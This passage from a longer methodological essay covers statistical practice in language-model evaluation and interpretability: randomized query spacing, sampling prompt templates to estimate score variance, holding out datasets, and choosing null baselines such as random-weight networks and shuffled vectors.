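These ratios are not direct evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Naam's METR figures were estimates based on a general capability index, and the 80 percent horizon is especially sensitive to the statistical model. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which the 80 percent horizon changed by about a factor of ten when the model allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

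METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have if it had followed METR's trend. Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate. If the difference persists, the doubling time, like the level, depends on the choice of tasks.

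## Randomizing the queries

A regular grid of test inputs can make a fast variation in a model's answers look like a slow one. Spacing the inputs randomly turns this false pattern into noise. A single template can also shift every answer in a study in the same direction. Using a random sample of templates lets researchers calculate how much their result depends on wording.

### Four ways to place ten queries

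Suppose a model's response to each whole number from 0 to 99 is the sum of the two digits, so that 47 gives 11. The true average is 9. A researcher who can afford only ten queries could place them in four ways:

- **Fixed grid:** 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90.
- **Grid with a random start:** a random number from 0 to 9, then every tenth number after it.
- **One random point per cell:** one random number from 0 to 9, one from 10 to 19, and so on.
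- **Fully random:** ten independent draws from the whole range.

The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated average. The last column is for a different response, a smooth wave that completes one cycle over the range and varies between −10 and 10.

| Design | Digit sum | Smooth wave |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 4.5 | 0 |
| Grid with a random start | 2.9 | 0 |
| One random point per cell | 0.9 | 0.4 |
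| Fully random | 1.3 | 2.2 |

The fixed grid contains only numbers that end in 0, so it gives an average of 4.5 every time. In the terms used in Subr and Kautz's *Fourier Analysis of Stochastic Sampling Strategies*, this estimate has bias but no variance, so repeating the study would not reveal the error. A random start removes the bias over many studies, but each study still tests only numbers that share one last digit. Both grids give the exact average for the smooth wave because the values at ten evenly spaced points around a full cycle cancel out wherever the points start.

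The same trade-off occurs in real problems. Computer graphics programs estimate the light reaching a point by sampling positions on a lamp. *Analysis of Sample Correlations for Monte Carlo Rendering* (Singh, Öztireli and colleagues, 2019) shows a scene with a round lamp in which a grid with a random start had an error of 6.6 percent and one random point per cell had an error of 8.3 percent. With a square lamp, the error was 13.4 percent for the grid and 10.4 percent for one random point per cell.

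Choosing one random point per cell is still a good default. Its variance is never higher than that of fully random points, according to Saarland University's *Realistic Image Synthesis* (2024). In a worked example from Queen's University, it reduced the average error of nine samples from 0.17 to 0.096.

### How irregular spacing turns aliasing into noise

Researchers often want a curve or a map rather than an average, and a random start doesn't help with that. In the last-digit example, querying every ninth number from 4 gives the last digits 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, which is the same false decline as before.

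Random spacing spreads the false signal over all frequencies, whereas a regular grid concentrates it at a few. To calculate its strength, suppose the real variation has frequency f and an analysis looks for a slower wave of frequency g. Each query at position t contributes an arrow of length 1 at an angle of 360° × (f − g) × t, and the length of the average arrow is how strongly the real variation shows up at g. On a grid, false waves appear where f − g is a whole multiple of the sampling frequency. The angle then changes by whole turns from one query to the next, so all the arrows point the same way and the false wave is as strong as the real one. If the positions are random, the arrows point in all directions and their average has a typical length of 1/√N for N queries, which is 10 percent for 100 queries and 1 percent for 10,000.

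Wold and Dippe brought this idea to computer graphics in 1985 with *Antialiasing through stochastic sampling*, as did Robert Cook in 1986. According to Physically Based Rendering's *Further Reading*, their work drew on experiments on the arrangement of light receptors in monkeys' eyes.

A small amount of randomness may not be enough to remove a false pattern. In 1960, Shapiro and Silverman found that aliasing generally persists when the points of a regular grid are jittered, or shifted slightly at random. It disappears with Poisson sampling, in which the gaps between points are independent and follow an exponential distribution. In the last-digit example, moving each query by at most one number would leave most of the false decline visible. Drawing one number at random from each block of nine nearly removes the decline, because every block contains nine of the ten digits. The expected answer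 then varies only between 4 and 5, while individual answers typically differ from it by about 3.

Irregular queries can also reveal variation with a period much shorter than the gaps between them. *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* (2017), a guide for astronomers, recovers a period of 0.01 units from noisy observations at least 2.5 units apart. But rounding puts random points back on a grid. If coordinates are rounded to whole degrees, variation with a period shorter than two degrees can still alias. With two decimal places, the limit is 0.02 degrees.

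Inputs that are irregular but not random can also create false patterns. The same guide describes a telescope survey that observed only at night, which produced false peaks in the results related to the one-day cycle. Numbers collected from web pages might cause a similar problem, since people favor round numbers.

### The cost in coverage

Fully random points leave gaps: if a researcher drew as many points as there are cells, about 37 percent of the cells would get none. On the land-water maps with 16,200 points, nearly 6,000 cells would be blank. Placing one random point in each cell avoids this, but dividing each of six variables into ten levels would already require a million queries. A Latin hypercube covers each of the ten levels of every variable once with only ten queries, though it leaves most combinations untested.

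The draws also have to match the intended population. Choosing latitudes uniformly would oversample the poles just as the original grid did. To cover the Earth's surface evenly, a researcher can draw a number u uniformly between −1 and 1 and use arcsin(u) as the latitude.

### Templates as a random sample

Wordings have no natural spacing, but researchers can still treat the templates in a study as a sample from all the templates they might reasonably have used. Suppose the model's long-run score varies between templates with a standard deviation of τ, and individual answers to a given template vary with a standard deviation of σ. With M templates and n different questions for each, the standard error of the average score is

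√( τ²/M + σ²/(Mn) )

If τ is 5 points and n is very large, a single template leaves a 95 percent margin of 1.96 × 5, or about 10 points either way. With 25 templates, the margin is about 2 points. Repeating the same question doesn't reduce the first term. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, explains that agreement between repeated runs supports conclusions only about that one prompt and model.

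The formula changes if every template gets the same questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) separates the variation due to questions from the variation specific to each combination of question and template. The variation due to questions shrinks only as the number of distinct questions grows. The next table shows the margins for a budget of 10,000 queries, with τ = 5 and σ = 40. This σ is about right for a model that gets 80 percent of questions correct. The last column is calculated assuming that half of σ² comes from differences in difficulty between questions.

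| Templates | Questions per template | Margin, different questions | Margin, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | ±9.8 | ±9.8 |
| 5 | 2,000 | ±4.5 | ±4.6 |
| 25 | 400 | ±2.1 | ±3.4 |
| 100 | 100 | ±1.3 | ±5.7 |

Spreading a fixed budget of queries over more templates always reduces the margin of error if each template gets different questions. If the templates share questions, adding templates leaves room for fewer questions, and the margin eventually grows again. Sharing questions still helps when comparing templates, because every template is then tested on equally difficult questions.

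### How much scores vary between templates

In early studies described in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), Sclar and colleagues found a gap of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning, and Mizrahi and colleagues found that paraphrases changed the ranking of 20 models. But the gap between the best and worst format grows with the number of formats tried, so it should not be read as a standard deviation. For scores that follow a bell curve, the typical gap is about 3 standard deviations with ten formats and 5 with a hundred.

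Newer measurements of τ range from less than 1 point to 28 points, and the scoring method can account for most of the difference. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. For Google's Gemma-2 on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation was 28 points when they compared the probabilities of the answer options, but 0.5 points when another language model judged whether the answers were correct. The first method would leave a margin of 11 points even with 25 templates, compared with 1 point for the second method with a single template.

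Messing also found a small effect of wording on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where average accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four wordings. That range suggests a τ of roughly 0.7 points. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, which model judged the answers mattered far more than the wording.

A low average spread can hide a few very sensitive tasks. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) measured the spread in scores for models that turn text into vectors, as a percentage of each model's average score. The median was 2 to 6 percent, but some tasks reached 30 to 45 percent.

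Even a modest spread in scores can be larger than the effect a study is trying to measure. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that can fill in several tokens at once. Using fewer steps makes these models faster but may reduce their accuracy. On GSM8K, a good template improved the score by much more than extra steps did.

Finding the best template and using it everywhere is not a reliable solution. In *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, the best and worst templates varied by task. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed with the evaluation conditions, especially in small tests.

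### Estimating the spread from a small pilot

Researchers can estimate τ before running a full study. They give every template in a pilot the same n questions and calculate the standard deviation s of the templates' average scores. Part of this spread is noise from using so few questions, so they subtract it:

τ² = s² − e²/n

Here e is the standard deviation that remains in individual answers after subtracting the averages for each question and each template. Suppose a pilot uses ten templates with 50 questions each, the template averages have a standard deviation of s = 6 points, and e = 30 points. Then τ² = 36 − 18 = 18, so τ is about 4.2 points. The pilot takes only 500 queries, but ten templates give only a rough estimate of τ. Even without question noise, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

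Messing recommends using a pilot of this kind, analyzed with a mixed model like the one in the GSM-Symbolic re-evaluation, to decide how to spend the remaining budget. On MMLU, a pilot with 30 questions showed that results varied much more across questions than across templates. The method therefore used all 200 available questions before adding templates. At larger budgets, its error was roughly half that of a study that used a single template. Asking each question three times with one template was worse still, with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the pilot-guided method.

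Another approach, from Polo and colleagues in 2024, estimates the whole distribution of accuracy across prompts instead of a single average.

### Varying several features independently

Random templates don't help if another feature always changes along with the one under study. A crossed design, like Devbunova's four combinations of context and format, solves this problem. When half the prompts in each context have benchmark format, format doesn't affect the comparison between tests and ordinary use, as long as its effect is the same in both contexts.

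Testing every combination of many features takes many queries. Five features with four settings each have 1,024 combinations. *SEAM* (2024), a benchmark for tasks involving several documents, instead draws the settings of each prompt at random and repeats the draw to make several test sets. Independent draws keep the features unrelated on average, although small samples can still be unbalanced by chance.

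The order of answer options is easy to randomize. Messing cites a 2024 study by Alzahrani and colleagues in which small changes in order moved models by up to eight places in an MMLU ranking. With random order, a model that favors the letter A, as those in the census study did, can't gain from an answer key in which A is correct unusually often. Researchers who want exact balance among four options can use four rotations of the list, which put every option in every position once.

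### Holding out whole datasets

A probe that has learned only the style of its training datasets can still score well on test items from those same datasets, which was the doubt about Devbunova's four-cell probe. A stricter test holds out one whole dataset at a time, trains the probe on the others and measures its accuracy on the held-out one.

For a claim about new datasets, the sample size is the number of datasets. If accuracy across four datasets has a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the mean is 5 points, no matter how many items each dataset contains. The 95 percent margin of error is about 16 points rather than the usual 10, because an estimate of the spread from only four values is very uncertain.

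*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows how much a comparison of models can depend on the dataset. It tested models on four safety benchmarks with four scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model and manages its work. Differences in how particular models did on particular benchmarks made up about 59 percent of the random variation. The analysis also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the ranking of models would carry over to other benchmarks and scaffolds. One version of the analysis gave 0.37, with an interval from 0 to 0.89, so four benchmarks were too few to show whether the ranking would carry over.

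### Narrow pools and hidden dependence

A random sample represents only the pool it comes from. Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o to paraphrase their templates, and *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) used GPT-5.2. If one model writes all the paraphrases, they may share features such as a polite tone or mostly full sentences. Hua and colleagues got similar results with more than 100 templates on ARC-Challenge, but using more templates doesn't show what a different writer would have produced.

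For example, suppose τ is 5 points because scores vary by 3 points between writers and by 4 points between templates from the same writer (3² + 4² = 5²). Twenty-five templates from one writer leave a margin of about 6 points, not 2, because adding templates from the same writer doesn't average out the variation between writers. Five templates from each of five writers reduce the margin to about 3 points.

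Averaging can also hide a dependence on wording. If one template gets the first half of the questions right and another gets the second half right, both score 50 percent and τ appears to be zero, although the wording determines whether each answer is right. Sadrieh found a similar pattern in four models, where an average of 54 percent of the variability for individual examples came from particular templates suiting particular examples. Hua and colleagues' data also show this variation. When people checked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates, the answers were all correct or all incorrect for only 73 percent of the questions.

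This variation can help identify inputs that a model is more likely to get wrong. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) tested seven models on whether inputs were unsafe, using several prompts for each input. In all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the models made more mistakes on the inputs whose scores varied most between prompts. Researchers who publish only the average leave out this information. A company that will use one fixed prompt also needs to know how the model performs with that prompt, rather than its average over templates.

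## Comparing against a system that lacks the structure

A null baseline can expose a pattern that redrawing the inputs can't, because every sample contains it, such as the question mark that gives away a question. Researchers can choose from many baselines, each of which removes some ingredients and keeps the rest. If the real result is stronger than the baseline's, the ingredients that the baseline keeps are not enough to explain it, but anything the baseline removes still could.

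### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, as was common at the time.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar demonstration with a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network, averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of a sentence, and computed principal components. Some components correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. Among 600 combinations of layer and component, for example, about 30 would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes such results.

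The correction doesn't help when a random network carries real information about the labels. Even with random weights, BERT gives each word in its vocabulary a fixed vector. The average over a review therefore roughly reflects how often each word appears, and words like "awful" may be enough for a probe to predict the tone.

The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with randomized ones:

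1. Choose a statistic, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out sentences, and calculate it for the trained network.
2. Build B null networks, for instance by giving the same architecture new random weights each time.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each null network, including training a new probe.
4. Count the null networks that do at least as well as the trained one, and use that number as b in the permutation-test formula, (b + 1)/(B + 1).

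The researchers used 100 null networks (B = 100), so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or about 0.0099. That is low enough for one test at the 5 percent level. A researcher who tested all 12 layers of BERT and applied the simplest correction for multiple tests, dividing 0.05 by 12, would need a p-value of about 0.0042 or less, which requires at least 239 null networks.

For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomized networks, though the trained network's advantage grew toward the later layers. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomized networks.

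In a third experiment, the researchers predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and randomized only the layers after them. Predictions from the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores. That figure is large mainly because the random networks' scores hardly varied, and it doesn't mean that the trained layers added much geographic information.

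The null also has to suit the method. The paper suggests, among other nulls, rotating the activations randomly. This is sensible for testing claims about single neurons, because a rotation mixes all the neurons together. But it is useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can rotate its weights to match and get the same score.

### Right angles between nested concepts

A dispute about how language models represent categories shows how much conclusions can depend on the null. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the vectors that a model uses to choose its next token. Each token in the vocabulary has one such vector, and the model is more likely to produce a token if the model's final activations point in the same direction as that token's vector.

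Park and colleagues reasoned that pushing the activations toward "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal word against a bird word. They proved that if concept vectors with this property exist, the vector for a parent concept must be at right angles to the difference between child and parent:

P · (C − P) = 0

where P is the vector for "animal", for instance, and C is the vector for "mammal".

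They tested this on Google's Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Each category is a list of words, and the list for "animal" includes every word on the list for "mammal". They first whitened the token vectors, rescaling them so that the vocabulary as a whole varies equally in every direction. They then calculated a vector for each category, similar to the average of its words' vectors. The cosine between P and C − P was close to 0, as predicted.

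They also added the difference between "animal" and "plant" to the model's final activations. This raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, but lowered the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only 0.06. These changes depend only on the same token vectors, not on the text the model is reading, so the result is not independent evidence.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) argued that the geometric results were "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". The cosine between two random vectors with n dimensions is typically about 1/√n, or 0.02 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so almost any two directions look perpendicular. The paper's plots showed the same right angles for five made-up categories of about 100 unrelated words each, and again when random vectors replaced the model's token vectors.

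### Why nested lists produce right angles

High dimension alone can't explain this result, because P appears in both of the vectors being compared, P and C − P. If P and C are unrelated vectors of the same length, P · C is about 0 and P · (C − P) is about −P · P, so the cosine is about −1/√2, or −0.71. When Park and colleagues paired each category with a randomly chosen parent, the cosines were far from 0.

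But the nesting of the lists can explain it. Suppose a parent category has four words whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so each word has its own coordinate. The child category contains the first two words.

| Vector | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, average of all four words | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C, average of the first two | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
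| C − P | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The dot product of the first and last rows is exactly 0, whatever the words mean. The same is true for any list of N such words and any part of it, because P · C and P · P both equal 1/N.

Park and colleagues accepted that they needed better baselines and added one in a revision of their paper. They shuffled the token vectors among the words, so that the list for "mammal" might now contain the vectors for "dog", "sandwich" and "running". The shuffle kept the nesting of the lists but removed their meaning. The right angles remained, so the original result was not evidence that the model represents a hierarchy of meanings.

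The team then broke the nesting by calculating each category's vector from a random 70 percent of its words, drawn separately for every category, so that some words used for "mammal" were missing from the sample for "animal". The cosine moved to about −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed close to 0 with the real ones.

The four-word example can be extended to predict the shuffled result. Let f be the fraction of words in each sample and r the number of times longer the parent's list is than the child's. On average, P · C is still 1/N, but P · P rises to 1/(fN) because the average now covers fewer words. The cosine is therefore about

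−(1/f − 1) / √( (1/f) · ((r + 1)/f − 2) )

For f = 0.7, this gives −0.24 if the parent's list is twice as long as the child's and −0.16 if it is four times as long. Nested lists of meaningless words should therefore produce the observed −0.2.

The real vectors behave differently because words in a category have similar vectors, so two samples of animal words have nearly the same average even if they share few words. Suppose the parent has 100 words, the child has 25 of them, and each word's vector is the sum of a part common to all 100 and a part of equal length unique to that word. The predicted cosine is then −0.02 instead of −0.16.

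So the critics were right that the original test couldn't distinguish real categories from meaningless ones, but the split test does. The right angles also depend on whitening the token vectors. When Park and colleagues only centered them, the cosines were no longer close to 0.

### Co-occurrence and word counts as baselines

The split test shows that real categories differ from shuffled ones, but it can't show where the difference comes from. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, repeated the test without a language model. They measured how often two words appear together, using the same measure as the work on the month circle, and found that on average it fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in the WordNet hierarchy. They then built vectors that follow this curve exactly and applied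 Park's procedure with the 70 percent samples. The cosines were near 0 for true parents but not for shuffled ones, although the results were more scattered than Gemma's.

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry need not come from a mechanism specific to hierarchies. Their comparison supports this, but it doesn't suggest that the hierarchy is absent. They built their baseline vectors from distances in WordNet, which already contain the hierarchy, so the comparison can only test whether the language model adds something to that hierarchy.

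They also used two shuffles as baselines when testing whether the main directions of variation in Gemma's vectors match the branches of small WordNet trees. One shuffle assigned vectors from the whole vocabulary to the words in a tree. The other rearranged only the vectors already in that tree, which is a stricter test because it keeps whatever the tree's words have in common. The unshuffled vectors matched the branches better than those from either shuffle.

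Park's procedure did not give right angles when Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, applied it to a hierarchy of mathematical structures, where inclusion is exact. Every group is a monoid, for instance, but not the other way round. Each concept had its own set of texts, so the inputs were not nested. The experiment used activations from whole texts instead of vectors for single words, so it doesn't directly contradict the WordNet result.

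Gangloff also repeated the analyses with vectors made from word counts in the same texts. Both the models' concept vectors and the word-count vectors reflected how close two structures are in the hierarchy, and the pattern in the concept vectors disappeared after controlling for the word counts. Neither kind of vector showed which of two structures includes the other.

In a different test, word counts did much worse than the models. Gangloff trained a probe on statements that a particular object is or isn't an instance of a structure, then tested it on structures it had not seen. The hard cases were near misses, such as the claim that the symmetric group S₃ is an abelian group, when it is a group but not abelian. The probe separated true statements from near misses with an AUROC of about 0.85 on a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.98 on one with 32 billion. With word counts, the AUROC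 never exceeded 0.58. So word counts could explain the distances between concept vectors, but not the information in the models about which objects belong to which structure.

### When a shuffle is too easy to beat

Shuffling can also remove too much. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026) studied small networks trained to solve physics equations, such as those for heat flow and shock waves. Each network receives a position and a time and returns the solution at that point. They recorded activations on a grid of 200 positions and 100 times, trained sparse autoencoders on them, and compared the features with physical quantities such as the steepness of the solution. They calculated these quantities from separate reference solutions, because a network's own output is bound to correlate with its last layer.

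An ordinary permutation test shuffles a quantity's values across the grid points. Every quantity in the study passed this test by more than five standard deviations. But the physical quantities change gradually across the grid, as the features do, and shuffling their values leaves only noise.

A shuffled baseline is easy to beat. With 4,000 test points, a shuffled field's correlation with a feature is typically about 1/√4000, or 0.016, so a correlation of 0.08 is five standard deviations from zero. The correlation between two unrelated smooth fields can easily be larger. If each field has only about ten regions that vary independently, their correlation will typically be around 1/√10, or 0.32, which is 20 standard deviations from zero under the shuffled baseline.

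Patil and colleagues therefore replaced the shuffle with null networks. For each of the six equations they used to develop the method, they ran the same analysis on the same grid with five untrained networks and 15 trained on the other equations. A quantity passed only if the network trained on that equation scored above the 95th percentile of the null scores. Of the 25 quantities, 16 passed when scored with a probe on the whole layer and 13 when scored with the best single feature.

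The table gives the probes' R² for some of the quantities. Burgers' equation describes a simple fluid in which shock waves can form, and its diffusion term measures how viscosity smooths the flow.

| Equation and quantity | Trained network | 95th percentile of null networks |
|---|---|---|
| Burgers, steepness of the solution | 0.850 | 0.425 |
| Burgers, diffusion term | 0.657 | 0.072 |
| Burgers with a new starting condition, diffusion term | 0.991 | 0.149 |
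| Modified Burgers, diffusion term | 0.988 | 0.616 |
| Heat equation, steepness of the solution | about 1 | about 1 |

The third and fourth rows come from a confirmation test on three new equations. The team recorded five predictions before training those networks, and all five held. One was that the size of the solution, which almost any network can represent, would not beat the null by a set margin.

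The last row shows a limit of the method. The heat network solved its equation with an error of 0.1 percent, but the solution is so smooth that every null network also allowed nearly perfect decoding. No score could have exceeded the baseline by much, so we can't infer from the tie what the heat network learned.

A feature can also beat the null networks without representing the quantity it correlates with. One network failed badly at describing a wave moving at speed 30, yet one of its features had a correlation of 0.94 with the wave's moving coordinate, x − 30t, and beat the null networks. On this grid, x runs only from −1 to 1 while 30t runs from 0 to 30, so x − 30t is almost entirely a measure of time. After the team removed the effect of time, the correlation was −0.04.

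To test whether the features mattered to a network's output, the team removed them one at a time. As a control, they removed other features whose removal changed the output by the same total amount. For the features that matched a physical quantity, 48 to 49 percent of the change fell in the fifth of the grid where that quantity was largest, compared with 21 to 26 percent for the controls.

### What a shuffle keeps

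A researcher could shuffle a field while keeping it smooth by sliding the whole field a random distance and moving whatever falls off one edge to the other. The field would then no longer line up with the features. This fails for a field that repeats, because sliding it by a full cycle changes nothing. In the ring example from the section on months, moving every label the same number of places would leave the circle in calendar order. Random vectors that change gradually from item to item would be a better null there.

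In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) show how strongly a baseline can depend on what the shuffle preserves. They used BERT's word embeddings to predict properties of things, such as whether an animal has fur, taken from the published McRae, Buchanan and Binder datasets. The McRae and Buchanan scores measure how well the ten highest-ranked properties match the real ones, and the Binder score is a rank correlation.

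| Dataset | Real properties | Shuffled, same share of zeros | Fully random values | Best possible with real properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The real McRae score is 25 times the random baseline but only 2.5 times the shuffled baseline. A predictor can probably get part of the score by always guessing common properties, but this only works if some properties remain more common than others in the baseline.

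Abdelhalim and colleagues report figures with a clear gap between the real and shuffled scores, although they describe the two as nearly the same. In a more damaging test, they replaced each thing's correct category with a random one and left its other properties alone, and the McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. A high overall score is therefore poor evidence that the embeddings contain the categories.

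### What untrained networks already contain

One objection to using untrained networks as a baseline is that their architecture and inputs already give them real structure, so a tie with an untrained network doesn't mean that the trained one lacks that structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about parts of speech. A word's identity reveals a lot about its part of speech, and that information survives a pass through random layers, so trained layers that do no better than random ones may still contain it. The paper therefore focuses on how much the trained network improves on the random ones.

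Comparing against an untrained network answers the objection for claims about what training adds. It is the wrong comparison for claims about what information is available in a layer, because the untrained network has that information too. The number-selective units, for example, are real even though they were more common in untrained image networks than in trained ones.

Untrained networks can also be too weak a baseline, since almost any training might produce a pattern that random weights don't. Comparing against networks trained on other tasks can rule out this explanation, but if those tasks require the same structure, the comparison will hide something the network learned.

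The table summarizes the main choices. The row for static embeddings also covers the word vectors Barenholtz used to test the maps of the Earth. The row for shuffled labels covers the shuffled captions Gröger and colleagues used to calibrate similarity scores.

| Null baseline | What beating it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels or pairings | A chance match on these inputs, including a probe that fits noise | Whether smoothness, wording or broad categories explain the match |
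| Shuffle that preserves smoothness | A match that any two gradually changing quantities would show | Whether an untrained network would match equally well |
| Untrained network | A pattern that comes from the architecture and inputs alone | Whether any kind of training would produce it, and whether the network uses it |
| Network trained on another task | A general effect of training | Whether the pattern comes from the claimed structure or from something that varies with it |
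| Static embeddings or word counts | A pattern that word associations alone can explain | Whether the additional information is the claimed structure |
| Random concepts with the same list sizes and nesting | A pattern that comes from the lists and the number of dimensions | Whether it takes more than a resemblance between words in the same category |
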